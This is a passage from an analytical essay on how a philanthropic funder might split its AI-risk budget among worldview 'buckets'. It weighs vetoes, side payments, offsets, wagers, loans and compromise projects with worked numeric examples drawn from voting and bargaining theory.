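Decision costs rise instead, steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs only some of the members and one of them asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they can't, because each member has a monopoly on something essential, their own consent. Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn members to do best. The ideal rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. If decision costs were negligible, a rational person would always choose unanimity, according to Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, a later chapter of the book.

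Under full autonomy in the illustrative example, the power concentration bucket loses 4.33 points from the other buckets' campaigns, and the misalignment and misuse buckets lose 2.33 points each. But each bucket also gains 3.33 points from its own campaign. An absolute veto stops all three campaigns, so without joint inspection it leaves misalignment and misuse worse off. Power concentration comes out ahead because it loses the most from the others' campaigns and still has a project to fund.

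A group doesn't need the same rule for every decision. Buchanan and Tullock think people will accept slow decisions and near-unanimity when a decision could severely harm them, for example by weakening their property rights. They mention zoning boards that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before an owner can put land to a new use. For ordinary public services, a smaller majority will do. A funder could likewise require every bucket's consent for a campaign to publish model weights, because publication can't be undone, and let each bucket make its routine research grants alone.

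### An experiment on unanimity

*Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) tested Buchanan and Tullock's hypothesis that people bargain harder when they hold a veto. In the experiment, 48 Oxford students divided £20 in groups of three. In each round, all three students proposed a division and voted on every proposal, and a random draw picked one proposal to count. If it had enough votes, the game ended. Otherwise, the pot shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. Half the students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. Everyone played 15 games with changing partners, and one game, drawn at random, determined their pay.

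In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. A gap like this would be likely even if the students voted the same way under both rules, because two people are easier to satisfy than three. But students with a veto were also harder to satisfy. In theory, a player who waited for the next round could expect about 30 per cent of the pot. Students offered about that much refused it 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. When the offer was clearly better, about 90 per cent accepted under either rule.

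The veto did protect players from bad deals. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave all three players at least 30 per cent. Under majority rule, more than three-quarters of the proposals in the last ten games gave one player nothing.

Holding out gained the students very little, however. In the few cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow into a second round, students with a veto had rejected offers averaging 28 per cent of the pot, and the next offer averaged 32 per cent. But the pot had shrunk from £20 to £18 by then, so the offer rose only from about £5.60 to £5.76, while the group lost £2.

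Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups, and that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules.

These experiments are better evidence about decision costs than about external costs. The students were dividing a gain, so no vote could leave anyone with a loss, whereas a merger of AI projects could leave the power concentration bucket much worse off by its own values. The 2013 experiment was also small, and the gap between 87 and 70 per cent was only just statistically significant. Unlike bucket teams, the students couldn't talk to one another. Talking might not speed up agreement, though, since Miller and Vanberg expected more delay under unanimity if players could announce their demands in advance.

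### Hold-outs and exaggerated objections

A veto is most useful to a bucket that would do relatively well in a deadlock. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, model negotiations that may break down, leaving each party with a fixed payoff. Under unanimity, parties with higher breakdown payoffs get more out of the agreement. In the illustrative example without inspection, the power concentration bucket has this advantage because it can fund whistleblower protection regardless of what the others do, while they can't fund anything they value without its consent.

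An absolute veto also gives the most power to the worldviews that oppose the most interventions. Suppose the funder adds a fourth bucket with 2 per cent of the money. Its team believes that any cooperation with AI companies makes them look respectable, and it scores joint inspection at −1. If it vetoed inspection, the misalignment and misuse buckets would each lose almost all of their 5 points, and power concentration would lose most of its 5. The new bucket could never have that much influence by spending its $1.8 million. Either a harm threshold or a minimum credence would prevent this, but a minimum credence would also deny a veto to a small bucket whose objection was serious and correct.

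Buckets may also exaggerate harms to justify a veto. Suppose the funder could support both joint inspection and a narrower inspection that doesn't look for secret loyalties. Misalignment, misuse and power concentration score the narrower inspection at 6, 6 and 3. No bucket objects to either option, so misalignment and misuse fund the narrower inspection and power concentration funds the joint one, which gives them scores of 5.67, 5.67 and 3.67. But the power concentration team could claim that the narrower inspection is harmful because a clean report would reassure the public about an AI system that was secretly loyal to its makers. If it then used its veto, the others would switch to joint inspection. Power concentration would gain 1.33 points and the others would lose 0.67 each.

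The funder would find this bluff hard to detect, because the argument is plausible and only the power concentration team knows how it really scores the project. A harm threshold wouldn't stop a team willing to exaggerate a bit more. Limiting each bucket to one or two vetoes a year might work better. A team that used a veto to gain 1.33 points would then have one fewer to use against a merger, which it scores at −8.

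### Honest mistakes

Buckets can misjudge a project even if nobody bluffs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants the common good and any one member can act alone. The member most optimistic about an idea will go ahead with it, and has probably overestimated its value. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

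In the paper's model, each member's estimate is the project's true value, *V*, plus a random error. A member acts if their estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors and the group has *N* members, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the project is harmful, with a true value of −1. One person deciding alone would go ahead with it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 40 per cent in a group of three and 58 per cent in a group of five. This is a strong argument against full autonomy for projects like publishing a model's weights, where it takes only one person to act and nobody can reverse the result.

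The same model is an argument against vetoes. If any member can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is identical with the sign reversed. Three buckets with absolute vetoes would therefore have a 40 per cent chance of blocking a project with a true value of +1. The paper's main real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some of these vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect a different judgement about the common good. In 2011, the United States defended its veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

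A majority vote does better in both directions. With three voters and the same errors, it is wrong about 7 per cent of the time, whether the project is worth −1 or +1. Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority votes as one remedy because the result in effect depends on the median estimate, so one extreme opinion can't decide it.

Another remedy is for members to allow for their own likely errors. In a version of the model where the true values also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, someone who can act alone should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. This is because their choice changes the outcome only if everyone else judged the project less favourably. Similarly, a bucket's veto changes the outcome only if that bucket is the most pessimistic, so it should ignore small negative scores. The funder therefore has a reason to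 set a harm threshold even if it trusts every bucket to be honest.

These results assume that everyone has the same aims and disagrees only because of random errors. That fits some disputes between buckets, such as whether publishing a new steering technique would help criminals. It fits the merger less well, since the power concentration bucket's score of −8 may come from caring more about tyranny than the others do. A majority vote would then overrule that bucket's values without correcting any mistake.

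Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own proposal. People who defied their peers have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* highlights this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including members of the public, might have supported Ellsberg. A funder could apply the second point by asking outside experts to judge a disputed veto, since a project affects far more people than the funder's three teams.

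### Blocking projects while AI development continues

Allowing a veto means treating inaction as harmless. In the illustrative example, a score of zero represents the world if the funder spent nothing, which isn't necessarily safe. AI companies would still train models, and governments and other donors would still make decisions about them. If the misuse bucket is right, a veto on access limits leaves people exposed to a danger the funder could have reduced.

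The funder can't solve this by letting buckets veto inaction as well. The power concentration bucket would veto the campaign for access limits, the misuse bucket would veto dropping it, and the funder would have no permitted option. A veto needs a fixed status quo, and whichever one the funder chooses will favour the buckets that find it acceptable. Buchanan and Tullock accept a similar consequence, that people who insist on near-unanimity may have to put up with the disadvantages of leaving things as they are.

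Mutual vetoes favor the bucket that prefers what would happen without the funder. For example, the misalignment and power concentration buckets might disagree about a bill to merge the leading AI projects. If the misalignment bucket vetoes any opposition to the bill and the power concentration bucket vetoes any support for it, the funder stays silent and politicians decide. This suits the misalignment bucket if the bill was likely to pass, and the power concentration bucket if it was likely to fail. The rule doesn't treat either bucket unfairly, but one of them may suffer a permanent loss.

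A veto also applies only to the funder's own money. If another donor would pay for the wide-release campaign, blocking it saves the funder $30 million without protecting anyone. The veto matters most when the funder is the only likely source of support.

Unspent money keeps some of its value, so the zeros in the example overstate the harm of deadlock. The misalignment and misuse buckets could save their $60 million for a year in which AI companies admitted inspectors. But some opportunities won't last that long, since a company can widen access to a model within days. A veto that expires could limit the damage. For example, any bucket could suspend a project for six weeks, after which the project would go ahead unless buckets with at least half of the credence still objected. For irreversible projects, the funder could allow a longer suspension or require every bucket's consent.

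### How two funds treat objections

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, averages its managers' scores instead of giving each manager a veto. According to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, which it expects to set between 2.5 and 3.

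With a threshold of 2.5, two scores of 5 outweigh a −2 (average 2.67) but not a −5 (average 1.67). In a small group, one manager's strong objection can therefore block a grant, but a mild objection usually can't. Among five managers, four scores of 5 would outweigh even a −5. If the scores in the illustrative example are halved to fit this scale, joint inspection averages 2.5, the bottom of the threshold range, and no other project averages more than 1.

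Averaging makes sense for managers who share a scale, but worldview buckets may not have one. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because a manager who privately scores a grant at −1 can lower its average by writing −5. Separately, ARM Fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing serious harm. It worries most about work that could greatly speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. This screen resembles a threshold veto, except that the managers apply it for the fund as a whole.

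Objectors have less power at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio in 2025, mostly from the Main Track, despite two public disendorsements. Tallinn can still adjust the final amounts, so a Recommender who wants to stop a grant has to persuade him.

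## Side payments between buckets

A bucket that can't veto another bucket's project can still offer it a side payment, which is money or another benefit given in return for changing what it funds. For example, the misalignment bucket could give some of its money to the power concentration bucket if that bucket drops its campaign for the wide release of models. The economic argument for allowing such payments goes back to a 1960 article about neighbours who harm each other.

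### Coase's argument

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagines a farmer whose neighbour raises cattle. The cattle stray and eat the crops, which sell for $1 a ton. The first steer destroys one ton a year, and the second, third and fourth add two, three and four tons to the annual loss.

If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, a third steer costs him $3 a year in compensation, and he keeps it only if it earns more than that after his other costs. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to get rid of the third steer, and he gives up that $3 by keeping it. The steer costs him the same either way, so he makes the same decision. The law determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd. Coase assumes that bargaining costs nothing.

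Coase also thought that harm between neighbours is reciprocal. He describes a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the question is which harm is worse. Conflicts between buckets are reciprocal too, because stopping wide release would protect two buckets but deprive the third of its favourite project.

Each side's alternatives limit the size of a payment. Suppose the farmer makes $2 a year from a field and the cattle-raiser, who is liable, owes him $3 a year for damage to it. The farmer would leave the field unplanted for anything over $2, and the cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3. If the cattle-raiser isn't liable, the farmer would never pay him more than $9 a year to keep the cattle out, because a fence would cost the farmer that much.

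Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* applies the idea of a market to the moral theories that one person finds plausible. As in Moral Marketplace Theory, which Lloyd developed with two other philosophers, an agent for each theory owns a share of the person's resources and can spend or trade it.

Ownership in Lloyd's theory includes the right to do things others dislike. Lloyd gives the example of someone who knows embarrassing facts about your private life and could legally share them with a tabloid. You can pay that person to sign a nondisclosure agreement. They will sign only if they prefer the money to the right to gossip, and you will pay only if you value their silence more than the money, so the deal benefits you both.

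If you offer a gossip money to keep quiet, the gossip loses that money by talking. Similarly, if other buckets offer to pay a bucket to drop a project that harms them, continuing the project costs it the payment. A bucket therefore has a reason to take the others' losses into account even if it cares nothing for their aims, as long as they are able and willing to make an offer.

Lloyd tentatively sets the price with a rule he calls Position Maximin, rather than the Nash bargaining solution, which can't handle moral theories that treat risk in unusual ways. The rule is limited to deals that everyone accepts and that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. A party's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of those deals that it likes no better than this one. The rule selects the deal under which the least satisfied party is as satisfied as possible. When two parties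 are bargaining over a single sum, this is the midpoint between the lowest price one would accept and the highest the other would pay.

### Paying to stop wide release

Suppose again that, in the illustrative example, AI companies refuse to admit inspectors, so the buckets can't fund joint inspection. Each has $30 million, and the default scores are 1 for misalignment, 1 for misuse and −1 for power concentration. The misalignment bucket offers the power concentration bucket *t* million dollars to put all its money, including the payment, into whistleblower protection instead of wide release. The misalignment bucket spends what it has left on the campaign for a single supervised project, and the misuse bucket still spends $30 million on access limits. The scores are:

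- Misalignment: [10(30 − *t*) + 1 × 30] ÷ 90 = 3.67 − *t*/9
- Misuse: [2(30 − *t*) + 10 × 30] ÷ 90 = 4 − *t*/45
- Power concentration: [−8(30 − *t*) − 5 × 30 + 4(30 + *t*)] ÷ 90 = −3 + 2*t*/15

The misalignment bucket does better than its default of 1 if it pays less than $24 million. The power concentration bucket does better than its default of −1 if it receives more than $15 million. Any payment between $15 million and $24 million therefore benefits both. If these two buckets negotiate alone over the size of the payment, Position Maximin and the Nash formula both give $19.5 million.

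| Payment | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, wide release continues | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $15 million | 2 | 3.67 | −1 |
| $19.5 million | 1.5 | 3.57 | −0.4 |
| $24 million | 1 | 3.47 | 0.2 |

The lower limit depends on how much the power concentration bucket loses by switching from wide release to whistleblower protection. By its own values, its $30 million adds 3.33 points if spent on wide release and 1.33 if spent on whistleblower protection, so it loses 2 points by switching. Each million dollars it receives is worth 0.13 points, and two-thirds of that benefit comes from taking the money away from the merger campaign. The misalignment bucket could therefore also make a deal by promising to leave slightly more than $22.5 million unspent.

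The upper limit on the side payment is about $24 million. The misalignment bucket loses 2.67 points from the campaign for wide release and 0.11 points for each million dollars it doesn't spend on the merger, so the two losses are equal at that amount.

The misuse bucket gains about 2.5 points or more without paying anything, but it would pay for the switch if it had to. By the same calculation, paying between $20 million and $27 million would leave both it and power concentration better off. Misalignment and misuse therefore each have a reason to wait for the other to pay, and if both wait too long, wide release goes ahead. They could instead split the cost. If each paid slightly more than $8.6 million, power concentration would accept, and misalignment and misuse would score about 2.6 and 2.9.

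These figures depend on linear returns. In the deal, whistleblower protection receives between $45 million and $54 million. If returns diminished, the power concentration bucket would require a larger payment, perhaps more than the misalignment bucket would offer.

### A right against wide release

Suppose the funder instead gives the misalignment and misuse buckets a right to stop wide release, as some of the vetoes would. The power concentration bucket then has to switch to whistleblower protection without payment. Setting *t* to zero gives 3.67 for misalignment, 4 for misuse and −3 for power concentration. This leaves the power concentration bucket 2 points below the default and between 2 and 3.2 points below the paid deals.

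The power concentration bucket could not afford to buy the right back. If it moved $10 million from whistleblower protection to wide release, it would gain 0.67 points and the misalignment bucket would lose 0.89. It would need to hand over another $8 million to offset that loss. The misalignment bucket would spend this on the merger, lowering the power concentration bucket's score by 1.07 points, more than the 0.67 it had gained. The power concentration bucket would also have to compensate the misuse bucket. If the bargaining succeeds, wide release therefore stops whether the other buckets have a right against it or have to pay to prevent it, as Coase's argument predicts.

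But the rest of the budget goes to different projects under the two rules. If the misalignment bucket has a right against wide release, it spends $30 million campaigning for a merger, but if it has to pay, it has only $6 million to $15 million left for the campaign. In Coase's example, the size of the herd doesn't depend on whether the farmer or the cattle-raiser ends up richer. But a bucket's money always goes into projects, and other buckets care which ones.

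Economists later called this argument the "Coase theorem", and they state it in several ways. A 1982 version that FindLaw quotes in a reference article assumes no "wealth effects", which roughly means that shifting money between the parties doesn't change what they choose to do. Buckets clearly violate this assumption. Under a 1988 version, changing the law affects neither efficiency nor the distribution of wealth, but in the illustrative example, the change in rights has a large effect on distribution.

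### Experiments on bargaining

*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists five conditions for the Coase theorem: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, full knowledge of everyone's preferences, and rational parties. A single funder can come fairly close to perfect enforcement, and its teams can negotiate easily if they work in the same office. The condition about preferences is much less realistic, because the funder learns each bucket's scores from the team that benefits from them.

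Bar-Gill and Engel tested experimentally whether perfect property rights are necessary, and their results suggest that property rights have a limited effect on efficiency. This is mildly encouraging for a funder that hasn't worked out exactly what each bucket may do with its share, since the teams might still find good deals. But the funder would still have to decide who pays, and that decision is worth at least 2 points to the power concentration bucket.

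The version of the theorem with no wealth effects comes from Hoffman and Spitzer's *The Coase Theorem* (1982), which also reports earlier experimental tests. That version also assumes that people will strike mutually advantageous bargains if bargaining costs nothing. This assumption could fail in the illustrative example, where any payment between $15 million and $24 million would benefit both buckets, but they could fail to agree on the exact sum. Some students in the unanimity experiment held out in this way, even though delay shrank the pot.

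A funder would learn less from a successful experiment than from a failed one. According to another FindLaw reference article, a theory that fails in a simple laboratory setting is probably wrong, but people may behave differently outside the laboratory. An experimenter can decide what each outcome is worth to each participant and then check whether the participants found the best one, but nobody can check what a merger is worth to a misalignment team. Participants who give up a few dollars also don't have to tell colleagues that they paid for a project they consider useless.

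### Who should bear the cost

Arguably, a bucket that harms another should pay for the harm rather than be paid to stop. The misalignment bucket would score 3.67 if wide release stopped without a payment, but it scores between 1 and 2 if it has to pay. The power concentration bucket is harmed too. It loses 2.67 points from the merger campaign and 1.67 from access limits, and neither of the other buckets has offered to compensate it. A rule that made buckets pay for the harm they cause would have to apply to all three.

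A harmed bucket may also have too little money to pay another bucket to stop. For example, the power concentration bucket can't afford to pay the misalignment bucket to abandon the merger campaign. Switching to access limits, its next choice, would lower the misalignment bucket's score by 3 points, and the power concentration bucket would have to give up its entire $30 million to make up for that. All $90 million would then go to access limits, which the power concentration bucket scores at −5, so it would be far worse off than at −1.

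One side in an example of Lloyd's has the same problem. Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate, and she divides her credence between a theory that favours climate change research and one that favours donations to global health. If she could do research part-time, the two sides could trade working hours for donations. If research has to be full-time, the climate side must buy all of the other side's hours, and the other side may prefer to keep them whatever the climate side can offer. In that case, both sides have Kathleen work as a software developer and donate her earnings.

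A bucket with very little credence could also do a lot of harm with little money. For example, a fourth bucket with an extra $1.8 million might favour a project that would hurt the misalignment bucket as much as the entire wide-release campaign. The misalignment bucket would pay up to $24 million to stop it, more than 13 times the fourth bucket's budget. If the fourth bucket cared only about that project, it might refuse any payment.

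Making the harmful bucket pay for all the damage has the opposite problem. A small bucket that objected to most of the others' work could claim compensation from all of them, and might receive far more than its credence justifies. The funder could scale the compensation by credence, but then it would no longer cover the harm. One could also argue that nobody has a duty to change their plans because of other people's concerns, but this is less convincing when all the money belongs to one funder. It would be sensible for the funder to forbid a few extreme harms outright and let the buckets pay one another to avoid the rest.

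### Threats and a limit on payments

Payments give buckets a reason to threaten to pursue projects they hardly want. Coase noticed this problem in the case of a cattle-raiser whose herd damages a farmer's crops. Which of them can make the threat depends on who has the right. If the cattle-raiser isn't liable for damage, he might temporarily enlarge his herd so that the farmer would pay him more to reduce it. If he is liable, the farmer can play a similar trick. Suppose it costs $11 to grow a crop worth $10 on the strip of land where the cattle walk. If the farmer plants it and the cattle eat it, he loses $1, but the cattle-raiser owes him $10 and would rather pay him not to plant.

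Coase thought such manoeuvres came before an agreement and had no effect on the long-run size of the herd. But they do affect who gets the money. *A magnificent business prospect* (Medema, 2014) finds that when economists debated extortion in the 1960s and 1970s, their conclusions about the Coase theorem depended on their models' assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that threats between buckets are harmless, especially since every dollar a bucket extracts changes which projects receive funding.

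Suppose the power concentration team privately scores wide release at 3, below the 4 it gives whistleblower protection. Without payments, it would fund whistleblower protection, and the scores would be 3.67 for misalignment and −3 for power concentration. Now suppose the team commits to funding wide release unless the misalignment bucket pays. If the talks fail, misalignment gets 1 and power concentration gets −3.33. The Nash formula gives a payment of $10.75 million, which leaves misalignment with 2.47 and power concentration with −1.57. The power concentration bucket therefore gains 1.43 points by threatening to fund wide release, even though carrying out the threat would leave it worse off.

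John Nash analysed threats of this kind in 1953. In his variable-threat model, each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. These threats determine the default, and his bargaining formula then determines the agreement. An effective threat hurts the other party a lot and the party making it relatively little. In the example, if the threat were carried out, power concentration would lose 0.33 points and misalignment would lose 2.67.

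In Nash's model, the parties have to carry out their threats. If the power concentration team were free to change its mind, the misalignment bucket could ignore its threat, because the team would rather fund whistleblower protection than carry the threat out. A funder should therefore not hold buckets to their threats, even though it enforces their agreements.

The funder could also cap a payment at roughly what the receiving bucket loses by switching. The table shows how this cap works for different true scores.

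| True score for wide release | Cost of switching to whistleblower protection | Limit on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 points | $15 million |
| 4.5 | 0.17 points | $1.25 million |
| 3 | None | $0 |

The limit prevents extortion if the funder knows the true scores. If the funder doesn't know them, a team that scores wide release at 4.5 can claim to score it at 10 and receive $15 million, a gain of 1.83 points over the default. The funder might reduce this problem by asking for spending plans before the teams know that payments are possible, but the teams would expect payments the following year.

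The right limit also depends on where the money comes from. If it comes out of the merger campaign's budget, $15 million is enough. If an outside donor supplied the money, the power concentration bucket would need $45 million for whistleblower protection to make up for the same 2 points.

A strict limit also gives the other buckets all the gains from the deal. At exactly $15 million, the power concentration bucket is no better off than under the default, so it has no reason to agree. The funder would have to allow a small margin above the cost. The size of that margin is a question of fairness and can't be determined from the scores.

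### Offsets

A bucket can also keep its favourite project and spend part of its money on an offset, which undoes the harm. If the misalignment bucket spends $10 million on the merger campaign and $20 million on whistleblower protection, the power concentration bucket loses 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 points from the campaign and gains 0.89 from whistleblower protection. The misuse bucket can offset access limits by spending about $13.3 million on them and $16.7 million on whistleblower protection.

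Suppose the funder requires every bucket to offset its harm completely. The power concentration bucket could fund some wide release only if it also paid for merger and access campaigns to offset the harm to the other two buckets. It would do better to put all its money into whistleblower protection. The results are then 1.26 for misalignment, 1.70 for misuse and 1.33 for power concentration. All three are better than the default, and the buckets don't have to negotiate.

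This rule is better for the power concentration bucket than any of the payments in the earlier table, but it depends just as much on honest scores. If the power concentration team reported a score of −16 for the merger instead of its true −8, the misalignment bucket could spend only $6 million on it. The rule also puts about $67 million into whistleblower protection, where returns would surely diminish. Some harms may also be impossible to offset. For example, better whistleblower protection may be of little use once a merger has given one project lasting control.

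Buckets are more likely to agree to offsets voluntarily if each harms the other. The harm between misalignment and misuse work is mostly one-way, so the misuse bucket would have to pay for safeguards on a new steering technique, or the funder would have to require them.

### Wagers and loans

Buckets can also trade across time by betting on future events. Suppose the misuse team thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack within three years, and the power concentration team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. The power concentration team could agree to pay the misuse team $10 million if the attack happens and receive $6 million if it doesn't. By their own estimates, the misuse team would expect to gain $3.6 million and the power concentration team $2.8 million.

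At least one team must be wrong about the odds. Lloyd assumes that all the agents inside one person share the probabilities that best fit that person's evidence, so they have no such disagreements to bet on. AI risk teams do disagree about facts, but the funder might learn more by asking them to compare their evidence.

Teams that agree about the odds of an event can still both gain from a bet on it if their money does more good under different outcomes. Suppose the event has a 50 per cent chance. The misuse bucket's money does twice as much good if the event happens, and the power concentration bucket's money does twice as much good if it doesn't. The teams agree that the misuse bucket will receive $10 million from the power concentration bucket if the event happens, and pay it $10 million if it doesn't. Each bucket then has an even chance of gaining $10 million when its money does twice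 as much good and of losing $10 million when it doesn't.

A wager can also work as insurance. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories each control 50 units of money now, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they will each receive another 50 later. The second theory would spend the later money on something terrible by the first theory's values. The first theory therefore spends all its present money on the second theory's favourite option, in return for a promise that the second will spend about half of any later money on something the first prefers. The expected scores rise from 0 to 35.7 for the first theory and from 100 to 114.7 for the second.

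Loans are useful when one bucket needs money sooner than another. In another of Lloyd's examples, two theories each receive 50 units in each of two periods. The first theory has an opportunity worth 10 points a unit in the first period, and the second has an equally good one in the second period. If they spend separately, each scores 750. If the second theory lends its 50 units in the first period and gets 50 back in the second, each scores 1,100.

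A misalignment team that expects the next few years to be decisive could ask the other two buckets for $10 million each now and promise to return more later, when it will need the money less. But laws and habits that form around powerful AI could be hard to change, so the misuse and power concentration teams may also think the next few years are decisive. If they do, they would have no reason to lend.

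### Who enforces repayment

Even an immediate side payment needs enforcement. If the misalignment bucket paid $15 million with no restrictions, the power concentration bucket could spend all $45 million on wide release. It would score 2 instead of −1, and the misalignment bucket's score would fall to −2. A single funder can prevent this by sending the money directly to whistleblower groups.

Wagers and loans are harder to enforce because one side pays long before the other. A misalignment team that owed $10 million might find an urgent new problem and sincerely believe that fixing it mattered more than repaying the debt. The funder would then have to take the repayment from the team's next budget, but might not if it shared the team's alarm. The other buckets should consider this risk before lending.

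The funder's credences may also change before the loan is due. Lloyd thinks a person shouldn't be governed by the "dead hand" of past evidence or past credences. Under his rule, the person should ask what the theories would have agreed to if today's evidence and credences had always been in place, so a theory the person has largely given up keeps little of what earlier contracts promised it.

Suppose the misuse bucket lends $10 million of its $30 million to the misalignment bucket for a year. The funder then changes its credences to 50 per cent for misalignment, 20 per cent for misuse and 30 per cent for power concentration. It has another $90 million to spend, so the new shares are $45 million, $18 million and $27 million. If the funder enforces the loan as written, misalignment ends up with $35 million and misuse with $28 million. Under Lloyd's rule, misuse would have had only $18 million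 to begin with. If it had lent a third of that, it would get back $6 million instead of $10 million.

Lloyd's rule makes sense for one person trying to act on their present beliefs, but real teams would be reluctant to lend under it. If the misalignment bucket used the loan so well that the funder became more confident in its work, the misuse bucket would lose part of its repayment as well as part of its future share. The rule would also cancel ordinary bets, because nobody would have accepted the losing side if they had known the result. Even Lloyd's insurance contract changes once the extra money arrives, so that the second theory has to spend only about 5 of its 50 units on the first theory's preferred option, instead of the 25 it promised.

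Lloyd avoids the difficulty in his model by assuming the agents believe that all future contracts will be rigorously enforced. A funder can't expect its staff to keep believing this after seeing it revise a contract. It would do better to repay debts as written and apply its new credences to the rest of the budget. It should also keep loans short and small, so that an old agreement can't commit most of a budget to a view the funder no longer finds plausible.

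A loan due after transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) is much riskier. A catastrophe could leave nobody to repay it. Economic upheaval could make the funder's assets worthless, or make everyone so rich that the repayment hardly mattered. If the misuse team thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the funder will be able to pay and the money will still be useful, it needs a promise of $25 million to break even on a $10 million loan.

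The misalignment team might gladly make that promise. It would have to pay only if civilisation survived, and by then the alignment problem might be solved, leaving the team little use for the money. The misuse team could still use the money well, because people could misuse an aligned AI. The loan could therefore benefit both teams, but the misalignment team's willingness to promise $25 million would be little evidence that it could pay.

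The power concentration bucket has much less reason to lend on these terms. If a small group has taken lasting control by the time the loan is due, the repayment comes too late to prevent it, and the group may not let anyone spend the money opposing it. This bucket should ask for something it can use sooner, such as staff time this year or the misalignment bucket's support for whistleblower protection while the laws are still being debated.

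## Compromise interventions

A compromise intervention is a project that all the buckets fund at the same time. It need not be any bucket's favourite, as long as each prefers it to the default outcome. Because every bucket pays at once, it avoids the problem with a loan that falls due after transformative AI, which the borrower may be unable to repay. Joint inspection is the compromise in the illustrative example, but only because the example gives it a score of 5 from every bucket. For real projects, a funder has to work out how good a shared project must be and then check each candidate against what each bucket fears.

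### How good a shared project must be

Suppose two buckets have *X* dollars each, and their favourite projects neither help nor harm one another. By one bucket's values, a dollar does *a* units of good in its favourite project and *b* units in a shared one. If the bucket acts alone, it gets *aX*. If both buckets pool their money, the shared project receives 2*X* dollars, which the first bucket values at 2*bX*. Pooling is better for that bucket if:

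2*bX* > *aX*, or *b* > *a* ÷ 2

As a rule of thumb, two equal buckets should pool their money on a shared project only if each, by its own values, rates the project at least half as good as its favourite. With three equal buckets, a third as good is enough, because the shared project gets three times the money each favourite would have had.

Few projects will pass this test for worldviews as different as animal welfare and global health. A project is more likely to pass it for the three AI risk buckets, since they all involve the same few companies and often the same models.

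Conflict between the buckets' interventions makes it easier for a shared project to beat the default outcome. Suppose two equal buckets each score their own favourite intervention at 10 if it received the whole budget. Each bucket's score for the default outcome then depends on how it rates the other's favourite.

| Score for the rival's favourite | Score a shared project must beat |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7 |
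| 0 | 5 |
| −4 | 3 |
| −10 | 0 |

In the three-bucket example, the default scores 1 for misalignment, 1 for misuse and −1 for power concentration. The misalignment and misuse buckets should therefore accept any shared project they score above 1 out of 10. If the buckets' projects had no side effects, their threshold would be 3.33. The power concentration bucket should accept anything above −1, which includes projects that are slightly harmful by its own scoring. Such a project would pass only because the default is so bad, and the funder should keep looking for a better one.

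When budgets are unequal, the larger bucket is harder to satisfy. Without side effects, a bucket with 80 per cent of the money needs a shared project at least 80 per cent as good as its favourite. A bucket with 20 per cent needs one only 20 per cent as good, because its partner adds four dollars for each dollar it contributes.

Diminishing returns also raise the standard a shared project must meet. Open Philanthropy's rough guess was that ten times the money does about twice the good. On that curve, doubling a project's budget improves its results by only 23 per cent, so two equal buckets that pooled all their money would need a shared project about 81 per cent as good as their favourites for the same money. But they would also have less reason to pool everything. If each put a fifth of its money into a shared project half as good as its favourite, and the rest into the favourite, each would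 get about 31 per cent more value than from the favourite alone.

That guess was about whole causes, and a single project may be different. Inspecting an AI company has high fixed costs because a team needs expert staff and secure equipment before it can find anything. If doubling the money tripled the results, each bucket would need to rate the project only a third as good as its favourite.

### Half-measures

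A proposal halfway between two plans can be worse than both, like splitting the bricks between the two mine shafts. Suppose the illustrative funder must take a position on merging the leading AI projects. The merger scores 10 in the misalignment bucket and −8 in the power concentration bucket, and no merger scores 0 in both. Someone suggests merging the companies into two giants instead of one, with no supervision.

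The misalignment team might score a merger into two large companies at −3, because the two would race each other harder than the separate companies had. The power concentration team might score it at −9, because both companies would be close to the government and no one else would be strong enough to check them. Each team would prefer the other's plan to this compromise. Both would also prefer a coin toss between a full merger and no merger, which has an expected value of 5 for the misalignment team and −4 for the power concentration team.

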